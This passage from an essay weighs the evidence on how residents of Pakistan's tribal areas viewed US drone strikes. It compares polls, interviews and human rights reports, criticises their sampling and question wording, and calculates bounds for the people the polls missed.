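Favourable answers fell by 23 points between 2010 and 2011, while unfavourable answers rose by only four. *Article Review 108* (Butt, 2019), a critical review of Shah's research, puts favourable answers at 29 percent in 2010 and 6 percent in 2011. The 6 percent combines people who thought strikes were sometimes justified with those who thought they were always justified. The "always" group was only 1.7 percent, according to the blog post *More survey gold from Understanding FATA* (Circling the Lion's Den,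 2012). By these figures, the share of people who gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable answer rose from 12 percent to 31 percent.

Other results also changed sharply in the same year. Circling the Lion's Den reports that fear of Talibanisation fell from 15 percent to zero, and support for allowing political parties to organise in FATA fell from 59.7 percent to 33. Opinions can change quickly in a war, but a worry shared by about one person in seven seldom disappears entirely within a year. It seems at least as likely that the list of answers changed or that CAMP reached different people. The apparent fall in support for the strikes from 29 to 6 percent therefore deserves less weight than the finding that about six in ten rejected them outright, which barely changed.

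Shah read the 2011 survey differently, claiming in a 2016 piece for the Carnegie Endowment that support for the strikes was highest in North Waziristan. If so, support was highest where people lived with the most strikes, which would fit what Shah heard in interviews. But the figures that other writers quote from the survey cover FATA as a whole, so they can't confirm or refute the claim.

Even if support for the strikes was highest in North Waziristan, it could still have been low there. Suppose that North Waziristan supplied a tenth of the respondents in CAMP's 2011 survey, and that every respondent who called the strikes justified lived there. Support in North Waziristan would then have been 60 percent. Any supporters elsewhere would lower that figure, and there were some, since Shia participants in Lower Kurram also favoured the strikes. If the one-tenth share is right, even the most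 generous reading of the survey falls short of the 79 percent in Shah's interviews.

### Yousaf's survey and Butt's table

By 2017 the United States was carrying out only a handful of strikes a year. That year Yousaf collected 132 responses from people from FATA, 87 of them online, for *CIA Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, published by the Center for Research and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank. Half the respondents were from Khyber, one of the calmer agencies, only about a tenth were women, and more than half were under 30. Yousaf found some of them through other respondents and says the sample doesn't represent FATA. Asked "Do you support US Drone Strikes in FATA?", 26 percent agreed and 69 percent disagreed.

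Yousaf also asked respondents for their reasons, which makes the survey more useful than its small size suggests. Of the 96 people who gave a reason for opposing the strikes, 49 said that they killed more civilians and 27 said that they were illegal and violated Pakistan's sovereignty, an objection that more accurate strikes would not address. Of the 33 who gave a reason for supporting the strikes, 18 said that they were effective against terrorists and 11 said that they caused less collateral damage than Pakistani military operations.

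Butt, a political scientist at George Mason University, put four of these surveys in a table to show that they broadly agree. The version below adds who did the fieldwork and what the interviewers asked about. It uses Yousaf's own figure of 26 percent, which Butt reports as 27.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Asked about | In favour (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, 2010 | CAMP | Supporting American strikes | 22 | 76 |
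| CAMP, 2010 | CAMP | Whether strikes are justified | 29 | 59 |
| CAMP, 2011 | CAMP | Whether strikes are justified | 6 | 63 |
| Yousaf, 2017 | Yousaf | Supporting American strikes | 26 | 69 |

Butt objects that Shah holds other people's data to a standard that Shah's own data would fail. Shah faulted the 2010 poll because many residents had fled, yet Shah's evidence comes entirely from a convenience sample of people who had fled. Shah warned that the poll's respondents may have given socially acceptable answers, but this can happen in any face-to-face interview, including Shah's. Shah also criticised other researchers for questioning FATA residents outside FATA, so Butt argues that Shah should be more forgiving of a poll that CAMP conducted inside it.

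The charge is fair, and it also applies to Taj, who trusts AIRRA's forms but dismisses CAMP's interviews in much the same places. Still, the surveys aren't all equally good. A random sample with known gaps is better evidence about the whole of FATA than a collection of contacts, though for Miranshah itself, conversations with people from there are better evidence than a regional total.

Butt's own comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because CAMP did the fieldwork for three of the four surveys. If it had trouble reaching certain villages, or if residents distrusted it, the same error could affect all three. The fourth is Yousaf's mostly online survey, which Butt lists without mentioning that it had only 132 respondents. Together, the four surveys provide roughly as much evidence as one and a half independent ones.

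Butt thinks opinion in FATA was mixed, and that North Waziristan may have been quite favourable to drones while other areas were less so. This is the most sensible reading of the surveys, because it doesn't assume that any of the researchers made up their results. Butt doesn't claim that the table refutes Shah, but relies mainly on Shah's interviews for North Waziristan.

### What the wording did

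The surveys inside FATA disagree most sharply about whether the strikes were accurate. In AIRRA's survey, 52 percent called them accurate, whereas in the 2010 poll only 16 percent said they mostly killed militants. But AIRRA's form allowed only yes or no, while in the 2010 poll 48 percent said the strikes killed civilians and 33 percent said they killed both. People who believed the strikes killed both would have had to answer yes or no on AIRRA's form. If all of them had answered yes, the 2010 figure would have been 49 percent, within three points of AIRRA's. Probably not all of them would have, and the surveys covered different places, but the answer options alone could account for most of the gap.

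Support also depended heavily on who carried out the strikes. In 2010, 21.5 percent of respondents supported American strikes, but 38 percent wanted the Pakistani military to launch its own. The two questions differed only in who operated the aircraft.

The pattern was stronger when New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow asked about pursuing militants by any means. Sixty-nine percent supported the Pakistani military pursuing them. Support fell to 27.5 percent if the American and Pakistani militaries worked together, and to 7 percent if the Americans acted alone. Much of the opposition to drone strikes was therefore opposition to the United States military, which 79 percent viewed very unfavourably. The question on American strikes named that military, even though the CIA ran the campaign. How people would have answered about the CIA is unknowable, but the results show that many residents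 who rejected American missiles did not oppose force itself.

A separate problem affects questions that ask people to rate one proposal at a time. The 2010 interviewers read out five long-term plans for governing FATA and asked how important each was as a goal. Adding together "very important" and "somewhat important" gives these results:

- rule by the Pakistani military: 78.5 percent
- a separate province: 69.5 percent
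- government as it then was: 64.6 percent
- the extension of ordinary Pakistani criminal and civil law: 57.9 percent
- joining Afghanistan: 47.4 percent

Making FATA a separate province and leaving it as it was were incompatible plans, but a majority of respondents called each one important. The shares for the five plans add up to 318 percent, so the average respondent called about three of them important. The pollsters wrote in their summary that 79 percent thought the military should govern FATA. Three other plans also had majorities on the same page, and a campaigner for any of them could have quoted that result.

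CAMP's 2009 results were very different, on a question about FATA's status that seems to have allowed one answer per person. Only 21.8 percent wanted to keep the existing arrangements, and 19.4 percent wanted full integration into the neighbouring province. Some opinions may have changed in the year between the surveys, but the question format more likely explains most of the difference. People can easily call several plans important when they don't have to choose between them, so a survey meant to find out which plan they would choose has to make them pick one.

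The same thing happened with drones within a single survey. A quarter of Yousaf's respondents supported American strikes when asked about them alone. When Yousaf listed several ways of fighting terrorism, including Pakistani military operations and jirgas, the traditional councils of elders, American drones got fewer than a tenth of the choices and jirgas got more than half. Some people who supported the strikes evidently didn't think they were the best method. Answers also depend on whether people rate each problem separately or name the main one. In 2010, when people rated each problem, 60 percent called drone attacks a very important one. In 2017, when Yousaf asked for the main issue facing FATA, one person out of 132 named drones and about a third named terrorism and militancy. That change is due partly to the fall in the number of strikes and partly to the question format.

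### What national polls add

Commentators often cite opinion across Pakistan as if it were opinion in FATA. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked Pakistanis about drones in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2014. Its figures started a long dispute, at first over how many people knew about the strikes.

In 2010, Pew's interviewers first asked how much people had heard about "the drone attacks that target leaders of extremist groups". Fourteen percent had heard a lot, 21 percent a little and 43 percent nothing, while 22 percent didn't know or refused to answer. According to *What Pakistanis Think About U.S. Drone Strikes and Why* (Fair, Kaltenthaler and Miller, 2014), Pew asked the later questions only of the 35 percent who had heard something. Among them, 23 percent supported the strikes, 32 percent opposed them, and 45 percent gave no opinion.

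On that description, one set of interviews gives three levels of support. Supporters made up 23 percent of the people who were asked, 42 percent of those who gave an opinion, and only about 8 percent of the whole sample. The 42 percent figure is the source of the claim that 40 percent of informed Pakistanis backed the drones. All three figures are correct, but a writer who leaves out the denominator can make support look five times as high as another writer does.

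The questions drew heavy criticism. Pew had asked about US strikes conducted "in conjunction with the Pakistani government" against leaders of extremist groups. *A Problematic Study of Drone Strikes in Pakistan (Updated)* (2014), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that Pakistan's government publicly condemned the strikes, so respondents may have thought the question was about a hypothetical joint campaign. The post also cited a New America Foundation count in which fewer than 13 percent of the strikes under President Obama had killed a militant leader. An update to the post noted that Pew, not Fair and colleagues, had written the questions.

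The 2010 poll in FATA suggests that the objection about joint action is right. Support there for an American pursuit of militants was about four times as high when the Pakistani military took part. Pew asked different people a different question, so the effect may not have been the same size, but Pew's wording very likely raised support. The answers still show that some Pakistanis would have accepted joint strikes on militant leaders, though the CIA was running a different kind of campaign.

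Murtaza Haider, an academic based in Canada, argued in the newspaper Dawn that the opening question was also misleading. A person could know about the missiles and the dead civilians and still truthfully say they had heard nothing about strikes on leaders in particular. If Haider is right, Pew's figures overstate how many Pakistanis were unaware of the campaign. Haider pointed out that support under the same wording had dropped to 17 percent by 2012.

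Fair and colleagues also examined who supported the strikes. The survey asked for opinions only from people who had heard of the strikes, and educated men with internet access were the most likely to have heard of them. To correct for this, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each kind of person is to give an opinion, then estimates what predicts that opinion, adjusting for the skewed group that remains. They found that men were 15.7 percentage points more likely than women to support the strikes, other things being equal. More education raised support and seeing the United States as an enemy lowered it, each by only about four points.

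They attributed much of the opposition to hostile coverage in the Urdu media. Haider replied that they had no evidence for this, and that in the same data people who thought the media had a good influence were more supportive of the strikes. The finding about gender is more useful for interpreting the surveys in FATA. If women there were also less favourable than men, surveys that reached few of them would overstate support. Yousaf's respondents were about 90 percent men, and they still opposed the strikes by more than two to one.

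In 2013, Fair, Kaltenthaler and Miller questioned 7,656 people in a much larger survey. Of these, 64.6 percent had heard of the drone strikes. Among those who had, 55 percent gave the strikes little or no support, 10 percent gave some or a lot, and 35 percent didn't know. That means about 36 percent of all adults surveyed gave little or no support, 6 percent gave some or a lot, and 58 percent had not heard of the strikes or had no opinion. Most people in the survey therefore did not express opposition, but opponents outnumbered supporters by more than five to one.

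Pew's figures for the same year are quite different. Butt reports that 68 percent of Pew's whole sample disapproved of the strikes in 2013 and 27 percent gave no answer. In 2014, 66 percent disapproved, 3 percent approved and 30 percent gave no answer. One possible reason for the gap is that people who have never heard of a policy may still disapprove once an interviewer describes it. Counting such people as having no opinion shows how many Pakistanis had a view before the interview, which is what a government needs to know if it wants to find out whether anger over drones is spreading. Counting their answers shows how they react to a short description, which is closer to what they would think if they knew about the strikes.

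Shah had two further objections to Pew. One was that so many people answered "don't know" that Pew typically captured the views of only a minority. Butt shows that this was true of the 2010 poll but not of the later ones. In 2012, 55 percent of respondents had heard of the strikes and 97 percent of those called them a bad thing, or 53 percent of the whole sample. The 2013 and 2014 majorities were larger. Shah's point holds for the 2013 survey of 7,656 people, in which only 42 percent expressed a view.

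Shah also objected that Pew interviewed too many city dwellers in a mostly rural country, and Fair and colleagues agreed. Butt answered that Pew weights its results and that Pakistan is no longer a rural country. Weighting counts each rural interview more heavily so that the rural share of the sample matches that of the population. This corrects the proportions but can't add the views of remote villages if the interviewers only went to villages near a main road. Still, majorities as large as Pew's would remain in a more rural sample unless villagers thought very differently from townspeople, and none of the critics showed that they did.

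None of this evidence shows what people living under the drones in North Waziristan wanted. The 2013 survey was large but excluded FATA. National polls show how much question wording and respondents' ignorance can change answers, and they record the views of Pakistanis who might suffer from retaliation or who resented the breach of their country's sovereignty.

### Who paid for the polls

Governments involved in the war paid for most of this research. The American embassy funded the 2013 national survey, the British government funded CAMP's surveys, and Congress funded the 2010 poll in FATA. AIRRA was partly an activist group. There is little sign that sponsors skewed the results in their favor. The 2010 poll found three quarters of residents opposed to American strikes, and about six in ten people in the British-funded surveys said the strikes were never justified. Neither result was welcome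 to Washington. Even the embassy-funded survey, in which so many people had no opinion, found far more opponents than supporters.

Sponsors can also affect answers if respondents guess who wants to know. A villager who thinks the Americans will see the answers may condemn the strikes in the hope of stopping them, or may be afraid to criticise them. The New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow do not say whether the interviewers in FATA told respondents who funded the poll.

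The choice of questions shows the sponsors' interests most clearly. The 2010 questionnaire has eight items on what would improve people's opinion of the United States, including visas, scholarships and medical aid. The answers would be useful to an American official trying to reduce hostility. The questionnaire has no question on whether families should get compensation for a relative killed in a strike, or on what warning a village should have.

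## What did interviews and ethnography add?

Open interviews let people explain what they think and raise matters that a questionnaire leaves out, such as compensation. Strict ethnography, in which a researcher lives among people for months, was nearly impossible in North Waziristan, so researchers relied on long interviews, mostly with people who had left the district or travelled out of it to talk.

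### Why Shah's interviewees supported the strikes

Shah's interviews began as a test of "blowback", the claim that drone strikes kill civilians and so drive survivors to join militant groups. In the summer and winter of 2015, Shah interviewed 147 displaced adults from North Waziristan. They included tribal elders, reporters, lawyers, businessmen, rights activists, teachers and students, along with leaders and members of the local branches of seven political parties.

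Shah found interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. In a reply to critics, Shah explained that people who were reluctant to discuss drones with a stranger were more willing to talk after a referral from someone they trusted. To avoid hearing from only one social circle, Shah sorted interviewees by occupation and background and looked for a range of people within each group, such as both Pashtun nationalists and Islamists among politicians.

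Later accounts give a larger total. *Drone Blowback* (Shah 2018) refers to 167 "well-informed adults" from North Waziristan, and Butt gives the same number for Shah's journal article from that year, *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (Shah 2018). Shah probably carried out another 20 interviews after writing up the first 147. The published percentages describe the 147 and may not hold for the larger group.

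Fifty-six percent of the 147 interviewees believed the drones rarely killed non-militants, and more than two thirds said most non-militants who died were known sympathisers or collaborators. Some interviewees may therefore have called a strike accurate even if it killed people who had never fought. Nearly a quarter said drones harmed residents psychologically.

Some people supported the strikes without believing they were accurate or harmless. Of those surveyed, 79 percent endorsed the drones but only 64 percent thought them accurate, so at least 15 percent endorsed them without thinking them accurate. The 21 percent who did not endorse the drones were too few to include everyone who agreed that they caused psychological harm, so at least a few of those who agreed must have supported the drones.

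Their main reason was hatred of the Taliban, who taxed residents and punished minor offences harshly, especially after the army made peace with them in September 2006. A student from the town of Mir Ali said that when the government abandoned people to the Taliban, "the drones were the closest thing to getting your prayers answered". Interviewees also resented the state, which had used economic blockades to punish whole clans suspected of sheltering foreign fighters. Most preferred drones to the army's offensives. Shah warns that this support doesn't mean the United States was winning hearts and minds, because it came from hostility to the Taliban and a sense of betrayal by Pakistan's government.

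These reasons concern American drones and might not apply to armed drones flown by Pakistan's own military. Someone who welcomed the CIA's missiles as an alternative to the army's shelling could well distrust the same drones if the army flew them. However, the 2010 poll found more support for Pakistani strikes than for American ones.

In *Precise and Popular*, Ansari (2022) reports similar views from interviews with 116 residents from all seven agencies and the Frontier Regions, two thirds of whom favoured the American drone campaign. Ansari had expected to find that drones killed more civilians than militants. One man from South Waziristan called the drone "a justice-delivering technology" because residents had no means of fighting the Taliban themselves. Supporters said they had opposed the strikes in the early years, when missiles often missed, but changed their minds between 2009 and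 2011 as targeting improved. However, people's memories of their earlier opinions are unreliable, and CAMP's surveys show no rise in support between 2010 and 2011.

In a rebuttal of Shah, Madiha Tahir, a journalist who had interviewed survivors of strikes, and Mahvish Ahmad, a doctoral researcher, called it "macabre" to ask people whether they would rather be killed by the army or by a drone. Shah replied that people caught between the army and the militants are entitled to weigh harms and benefits, and that researchers have no right to question their conclusion. Also asking about a third option, such as a district with working police and courts, would have partly met Tahir and Ahmad's objection.

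### What survivors and witnesses described

The best-known account of the harm is Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law's *Living Under Drones* (2012). Staff and students from the schools' human rights clinics carried out more than 130 interviews on two trips to Pakistan that year. Sixty-nine interviewees were from North Waziristan and had survived or witnessed strikes, lived under surveillance or lost relatives. Only one of them was a woman. The other interviewees included officials, doctors, aid workers and journalists. The clinics held no interviews in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), so people from Waziristan travelled between eight hours and several days to reach them.

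Many interviewees described changes in their everyday behaviour. Neighbours waited before helping the wounded, because a second missile sometimes followed the first. Faheem Qureshi, a teenager who lost an eye in a strike in January 2009, said usually nobody went near the bodies for half an hour. A health professional said one aid organisation made its staff wait six hours. People stayed away from funerals because drones had struck mourners, and some parents took their children out of school. One man no longer let his children visit homes that had guests, and a teenager said more than two people could not sit together outside.

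The fear also made people reluctant to hold jirgas, which settle local disputes. On 17 March 2011, missiles killed about 40 people at a jirga in the town of Datta Khel, where elders had met to resolve a quarrel over a chromite mine. The elders had told the local army post about the meeting ten days in advance. Those attending had felt safe because they believed drones struck only terrorists and people working against the government. After the strike, wives and mothers begged the surviving elders not to gather again.

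Residents did not know exactly what behaviour would lead to a missile strike, so they gave up anything they thought might. Casualty counts leave out this harm. It could arise under any system that picks out people by their patterns of behaviour, including one that uses AI, if nobody tells residents which patterns count as suspicious.

*Will I be next?*, a report by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, draws on more than 60 interviews from late 2012 to September 2013, some of them inside North Waziristan. Its title comes from Nabeela, an eight-year-old whose grandmother, Mamana Bibi, was gathering vegetables in October 2012 when a missile killed her in front of her grandchildren. Nabeela said drones had not scared her before the strike. Amnesty examined nine of the 45 drone strikes reported in the district between January 2012 and August 2013. It worried that local actors might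 coerce witnesses or feed it false information, so it used several local teams that worked separately and then compared their findings. It also checked testimony against photographs, video and satellite images.

Tahir spent two years reporting in Pakistan and made a film, *Wounds of Waziristan*, about people whose relatives had died in drone strikes. Tahir told Gottinger in 2013 that those directly affected wanted the bombing to stop and did not care whether the CIA or the military was responsible. They called the dead *shahid*, or martyrs, a word for people killed in a political cause. Psychiatrists told Tahir that drones and insurgents caused different kinds of stress. People felt, rightly or wrongly, that they could survive the insurgents by keeping out of their way. They did not feel this way about drones, because they could not speak to the operator or learn why the operator had targeted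 someone.

If the psychiatrists are right, people's fear of drones should depend on whether they think they know who is being targeted. A man from North Waziristan told Ansari that drones had hovered over his village for weeks but never struck, "because we didn't have any militants in our area". Like the elders at Datta Khel, he thought he knew who would be targeted. This may help explain why testimony from one district differed so much. People who believed that the drones spared civilians could live beneath them fairly calmly, while those who had seen a strike kill neighbours or relatives had lost that reassurance.

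### Fair's objections

Christine Fair, a co-author of the studies of national opinion, attacked the law schools' and Amnesty's research in Good Authority's *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan* (2014). Her main objection to the law schools' study is that opponents of the drone programme helped produce it. The British charity Reprieve proposed the study to Stanford. Reprieve's Pakistani partner, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, found most of the 69 witnesses and victims, nine of whom were its legal clients. The two organisations paid travel costs for most of the 69, and their researchers sat in on some interviews. Fair argues that people who depended on the foundation to get home, or who hoped for another trip, had reason to say what it wanted to hear.

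Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law disclosed these arrangements and had practical reasons for them. Outsiders could not enter FATA, many residents distrusted Westerners, and the foundation was the most prominent legal advocate for drone victims. The clinics say that they designed and wrote the study independently and did not pay interviewees. They compared accounts with news reports and other interviews, and looked at identity cards, medical records and photographs where people had them. These checks help establish who died and where, but they can't show whether people who feared drones feared the Taliban more, or how many of the families the foundation never approached welcomed the strikes.

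Fair also objects that the researchers picked unusually deadly strikes, which don't show readers what a typical strike is like. That is a good reason not to generalise from these cases, but a weak objection to choosing them, because Amnesty was looking for unlawful killings and said it had not attempted a comprehensive survey.

The objection about trauma is stronger. Residents also lived with suicide bombings, Taliban murders and Pakistani air strikes. The chief of Pakistan's air force said it dropped 10,600 bombs in two years of operations against insurgents. The CIA carried out 379 drone strikes in the ten years to September 2014. A psychiatrist treating someone from Waziristan for insomnia can't easily tell which of these caused it. Some of the clinics' interviewees said life had been free of problems before the drones came, which is hard to believe of a place where militants had been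 settling since late 2001.

Fair is wrong, though, to say the researchers considered only drones. The clinics acknowledged the harm the Taliban did, and explained that they concentrated on drones because Americans knew so little about their effects. Amnesty International quotes a man from the village of Tappi who feared that militants would set off a bomb and the army would respond with mortars. The cause of a habit is also easier to find than the cause of a symptom. Someone who waits half an hour before approaching a burning house, in case a second missile comes, is plainly reacting to the way the strikes were carried out.

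Fair goes too far in doubting that residents could hear the drones, on the grounds that they mostly flew too high. David Rohde, an American journalist whom the Taliban held in FATA for months, described the buzz of a distant propeller as "a constant reminder of imminent death". Rohde had no connection with the foundation that arranged the clinics' interviews.

### Do the objections apply to Shah?

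Fair also faults the clinics and Amnesty for leaving out residents who supported the drones, and Shah's interviews help fill that gap. But Shah's sample has similar weaknesses. The interviewees were chosen by their acquaintances rather than by a campaign group, and people tend to recommend others who think like them. Sorting interviewees into categories helps only partly, since a nationalist politician and a reporter can belong to the same circle of friends.

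The people Shah lists were also unusually prominent. Only about 17 percent of FATA's population could read, according to government figures cited by the clinics, yet Shah lists many lawyers, teachers, reporters and students and mentions no farmers or labourers. Ansari, whose interviewees came from similar professions, found some sympathy for al-Qaeda and related groups among poorer families and supporters of religious parties. If poorer people were also less supportive of the strikes, both samples overstate support. Tribal elders had particular reason to hate the Taliban, who had killed many of them, partly to take control of local business.

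The clinics' interviewees may have blamed drones for too much, and Shah's may have given them too much credit. Most of Shah's interviewees believed the drone campaign had crippled the Taliban. But Shah spoke to them after the army had launched a huge ground offensive in the same district, and residents would struggle to separate its effects from those of the drones.

More than a dozen of Shah's interviewees said they were relatives of drone victims, and Shah reports that they wanted redress rather than revenge. Their opinion of the strikes would be especially useful because they had suffered the same kind of loss as many of the people the clinics interviewed, but Shah's reply doesn't include the number of them who endorsed the drones.

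The sample is much better suited to the question Shah set out to answer. Most interviewees knew or had heard of someone from their clan or village with links to militants, and Shah reports that none thought the loss of a relative in a drone strike was the reason. One elder from Miranshah said this was possible, but that he knew almost every family in his area and had never come across a case. A well-connected elder is a good witness to who joined the Taliban and why, although he could miss young men who joined in secret. He is a much less reliable source on how labourers feel about drone strikes.

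### The Associated Press inquiry

The dispute over accuracy is partly factual, and the Associated Press, an American news agency, spent nearly six months investigating it. Its reporter visited the sites of 10 of the deadliest strikes of the previous 18 months in North Waziristan and spoke to about 80 villagers. *New light on Pakistani drone wars death toll*, the agency's account carried by the Center for Public Integrity, reports that the strikes killed at least 194 people. Villagers identified at least 138 of them, or about 70 percent, as militants. The other 56 were civilians or tribal police, 38 of whom died at Datta Khel on 17 March 2011. Excluding those 38 deaths, militants made up 138 of 156 deaths, or 88 percent.

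The inquiry found that most of the dead were militants, contrary to what many critics said. But it also found previously unreported civilian deaths in two of the ten strikes, including seven on 14 August 2010, according to Informed Comment (2012). Associated Press' *AP investigation of US drone strikes in Pakistan* records that American officials said only militants had died in a strike on 6 May 2011, while villagers counted six tribesmen among the 16 dead.

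Fair praises the inquiry as proof that researchers could reach the strike sites. A local reporter could, but the army would not have let in American law students. Fair also criticises the human rights researchers for choosing strikes for their death toll, but the agency did the same. It still concluded that most of the dead were militants, so choosing deadly strikes doesn't guarantee findings critical of drones.

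The numbers depend on what villagers said about who was a militant, and fear or loyalty could have influenced their answers. PBS's *Study Suggests Majority of Those Killed in Pakistan Drone Strikes Are Militants* quotes a local reporter who had collected missile fragments, counted graves, and been locked up by both the Taliban and the army at various times. The reporter wrote, "Even I can say very little for certain about what has happened."

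Some events are nevertheless well established. American officials insisted that everyone killed at Datta Khel was an insurgent. Nine witnesses, survivors and relatives told the clinics otherwise, as did the Pakistani military and the villagers who spoke to the Associated Press. Ansari's interviewees who supported the drones acknowledged that the strike had killed civilians. Because supporters and opponents of the campaign agree on this, it is hard to attribute the account to whoever arranged the interviews.

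### Harms, reasons and percentages

A single credible witness can establish that a harm exists. If one aid organisation made its staff wait six hours before going to a strike site, fear of a second missile was delaying medical care, regardless of how researchers found that organisation. Interviews can establish people's reasons in much the same way. Shah's interviews leave little doubt that some people who lived under the drones sincerely wanted them, and show why. Before those interviews, an outsider could have dismissed such people as an invention of the CIA's defenders.

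Interviews with people chosen in this way can't show how common a view is. Tahir and Ahmad objected that Shah set percentages from 147 interviews beside percentages from random surveys, as though the two were comparable. Shah answered that the article clearly said the sample was unrepresentative and that percentages are easier to read than raw numbers. Both points are true, but a newspaper reader will probably still take "79 percent" as a poll result. Tahir and Ahmad say they have interviewed more people than Shah did and don't draw such figures from them.

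The North Waziristan results of CAMP's 2011 survey did come out during the argument, and they are the best available check on Shah's 79 percent. Tahir and Ahmad report that 16.3 percent of respondents there thought the strikes were always or sometimes justified, and 58 percent said they never were. Shah puts the favourable share at 21 percent rather than 16.3, but both figures are far below 79.

Some arithmetic shows how much of this gap the choice of interviewees could explain. If a share *s* of residents support the strikes, and a supporter is *k* times as likely as an opponent to be interviewed, supporters make up *ks*/(*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the sample. If residents were evenly divided, supporters would have had to be about 3.8 times as likely to be interviewed for Shah to find 79 percent support. That could easily happen when people recommend their friends. If only 21 percent of residents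 supported the strikes, the ratio would have had to be about 14, which is much harder to believe.

Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. CAMP asked whether strikes were justified, which is a stricter test than whether someone endorses them. It also asked in 2011, when the Taliban still held much of the district, whereas Shah asked people who had left the district. Support in North Waziristan in 2015 could have been anywhere between CAMP's figure and Shah's, and more interviews of the same kind would not narrow the range.

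The interviews are more useful for showing what a survey should ask. The published polls asked whether people supported the strikes, but asked little about how the operators carried them out. The clinics' witnesses objected to particular practices, such as firing again when rescuers arrived and striking funerals and jirgas (councils of elders). Many supporters of the drones might object to these practices too. A pollster could ask a random sample whether they would accept strikes on militants if the operators never fired on rescuers, mourners or jirgas.

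## How can people who have fled or cannot be visited be sampled?

To draw a random sample, a pollster first needs a list of everyone who might be picked. In peacetime, a census provides that list. In a war, people leave the places where the census counted them, and soldiers or militants block the roads pollsters would use to reach those who stay.

### How interviewers draw a household sample

Most face-to-face polls follow the same four steps.

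1. The pollster starts from a sampling frame, a list of places with the number of people in each, usually from the latest census.
2. The pollster picks places at random, giving a village with twice as many people twice the chance.
3. Interviewers hold the same number of interviews in every chosen place and find households by a fixed rule.
4. In each household, they pick one adult at random.

The World Bank's record of the 2024 Gallup World Poll in the Palestinian territories describes a standard household sample. Gallup chose 100 localities from the 2017 census. In each household, interviewers listed everyone aged 15 or over, and a computer program picked one of them. Gallup left out all of Gaza because of the war.

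The steps give everyone in the region the same chance of an interview because village size cancels out. Suppose a pollster picks *a* villages and interviews *k* people in each. If a village has *N*ᵢ of the region's *N* people, each villager's chance of an interview is *a* × (*N*ᵢ/*N*) × (*k*/*N*ᵢ), which simplifies to *ak*/*N*.

This holds only while the census is right. If *M*ᵢ people now live in the village, each person's chance of being chosen becomes (*ak*/*N*) × (*N*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ). In a village where the census counted 2,000 people and 500 remain, each of them has four times the usual chance. Someone in a camp that did not exist at the time of the census has no chance. If the village is empty, interviewers have to go somewhere else, probably somewhere calmer.

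The 2010 poll in FATA used a twelve-year-old census, so it was open to all these errors. In each village, CAMP's interviewers turned right from their starting points to look for women and left to look for men, a rule meant to stop them from choosing houses that looked friendly. The rule could not account for houses where nobody came to the door. New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow report 1,294 contacts, the sum of 1,000 interviews and 294 refusals, so the count apparently leaves out empty houses. The number of empty houses would have been useful because people were fleeing the region.

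CAMP interviewed 635 men and 365 women across FATA, and no women at all in North or South Waziristan.

### How far could missing people change the 2010 result?

The people interviewers missed could have held any opinion, but the number of people missed limits how much their answers could have changed the result. The economist Charles Manski developed this idea into a general method. For a yes-or-no question, a researcher calculates the result as if every missing person had said yes, then as if every one had said no, and reports the two results as upper and lower bounds.

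In the 2010 poll, the 294 refusals alone could not have overturned the majority. Of the 1,294 people contacted, 754 opposed the strikes and 215 supported them. The other 325 were the 294 who refused and 31 who gave an interview but did not answer about the strikes. Opposition among everyone contacted would be 58 percent if all 325 supported the strikes and 83 percent if they all opposed them.

People outside the sampling frame are a bigger problem, because nobody knows how many there were. Suppose they made up a share *m* of the population and all supported the strikes. If *L* is the share opposed among people inside the frame, opposition in the whole population would be (1 − *m*) × *L*. A majority is certain only if *m* is below 1 − 1/(2*L*). If *L* is 75.4 percent, as it was among people who gave interviews, the limit is about 34 percent of the population. If every missing opinion among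 the 1,294 contacts also counts as support, *L* falls to 58.3 percent and the limit to about 14 percent.

The women of the two Waziristans alone are nearly enough to reach that lower limit. If CAMP interviewed equal numbers of men and women elsewhere, as its plan of starting points implies, the 270 extra men must have come from these two agencies, which would then have supplied 27 percent of the sample. CAMP allotted interviews by population, so the women there were probably about 13.5 percent of FATA's adults. The table shows how the bounds widen as more missing people are included.

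| Population | Lowest possible opposition (%) | Highest possible opposition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 people who gave interviews | 75.4 | 78.5 |
| All 1,294 people contacted | 58.3 | 83.4 |
| All adults, if only the women of the two Waziristans were outside the frame | 50.4 | 85.6 |
| All adults, if a third were outside the frame | 38.8 | 88.9 |

The bounds assume that people answered truthfully. If fear led some supporters to say that they opposed the strikes, the lower bounds should be even lower. The bounds also leave out chance error. Subtracting the poll's three-point margin reduces the lower bounds from 34 and 14 percent to about 31 and 10. Three points is too small a margin, because neighbours tend to think alike, so eight interviews in one village provide less information than eight spread across FATA.

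The last row of the table is a realistic possibility. Almost a third of FATA's population was displaced in 2009, and it is unclear how many were still away when interviews began the next summer. The poll therefore cannot prove that most residents opposed the strikes. But the missing people would have had to be unusually favourable to the strikes to overturn the majority. Even if a third of the population was outside the sampling frame and everyone who refused to answer was a supporter, a majority still opposed the strikes as long as about a third of the missing people did. In CAMP's survey a year later, 58 percent of respondents in North Waziristan said that strikes were never justified. If people answered honestly, most FATA residents very probably opposed the strikes.

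The poll is much weaker evidence about North Waziristan. It excluded women, who were about half the adults there. If 75 percent of the men opposed the strikes, opposition among all adults could have been from 37.5 to 87.5 percent. Even if every man had opposed them, the poll could have shown only that at least about half of the district's adults did.

### Interviewing people where they have fled to

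When people have left their villages, pollsters can also sample the places they went to. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research (PSR or PCPSR), an institute in Ramallah, has done this throughout the war in Gaza.

For its March 2024 poll, PSR chose 75 locations in southern and central Gaza. Some were counting areas, the small districts that the Palestinian statistics bureau uses for its census. Others were schools and public buildings used as shelters, or clusters of tents. *Misbar Finds Discrepancies in IOF's Claims of Hamas Falsifying PSR Opinion Poll* (Abo Marq, 2024), an article for an Arab fact-checking site, reports that interviewers stayed out of areas with daily fighting or Israeli troops. People still living in those areas therefore could not be selected.

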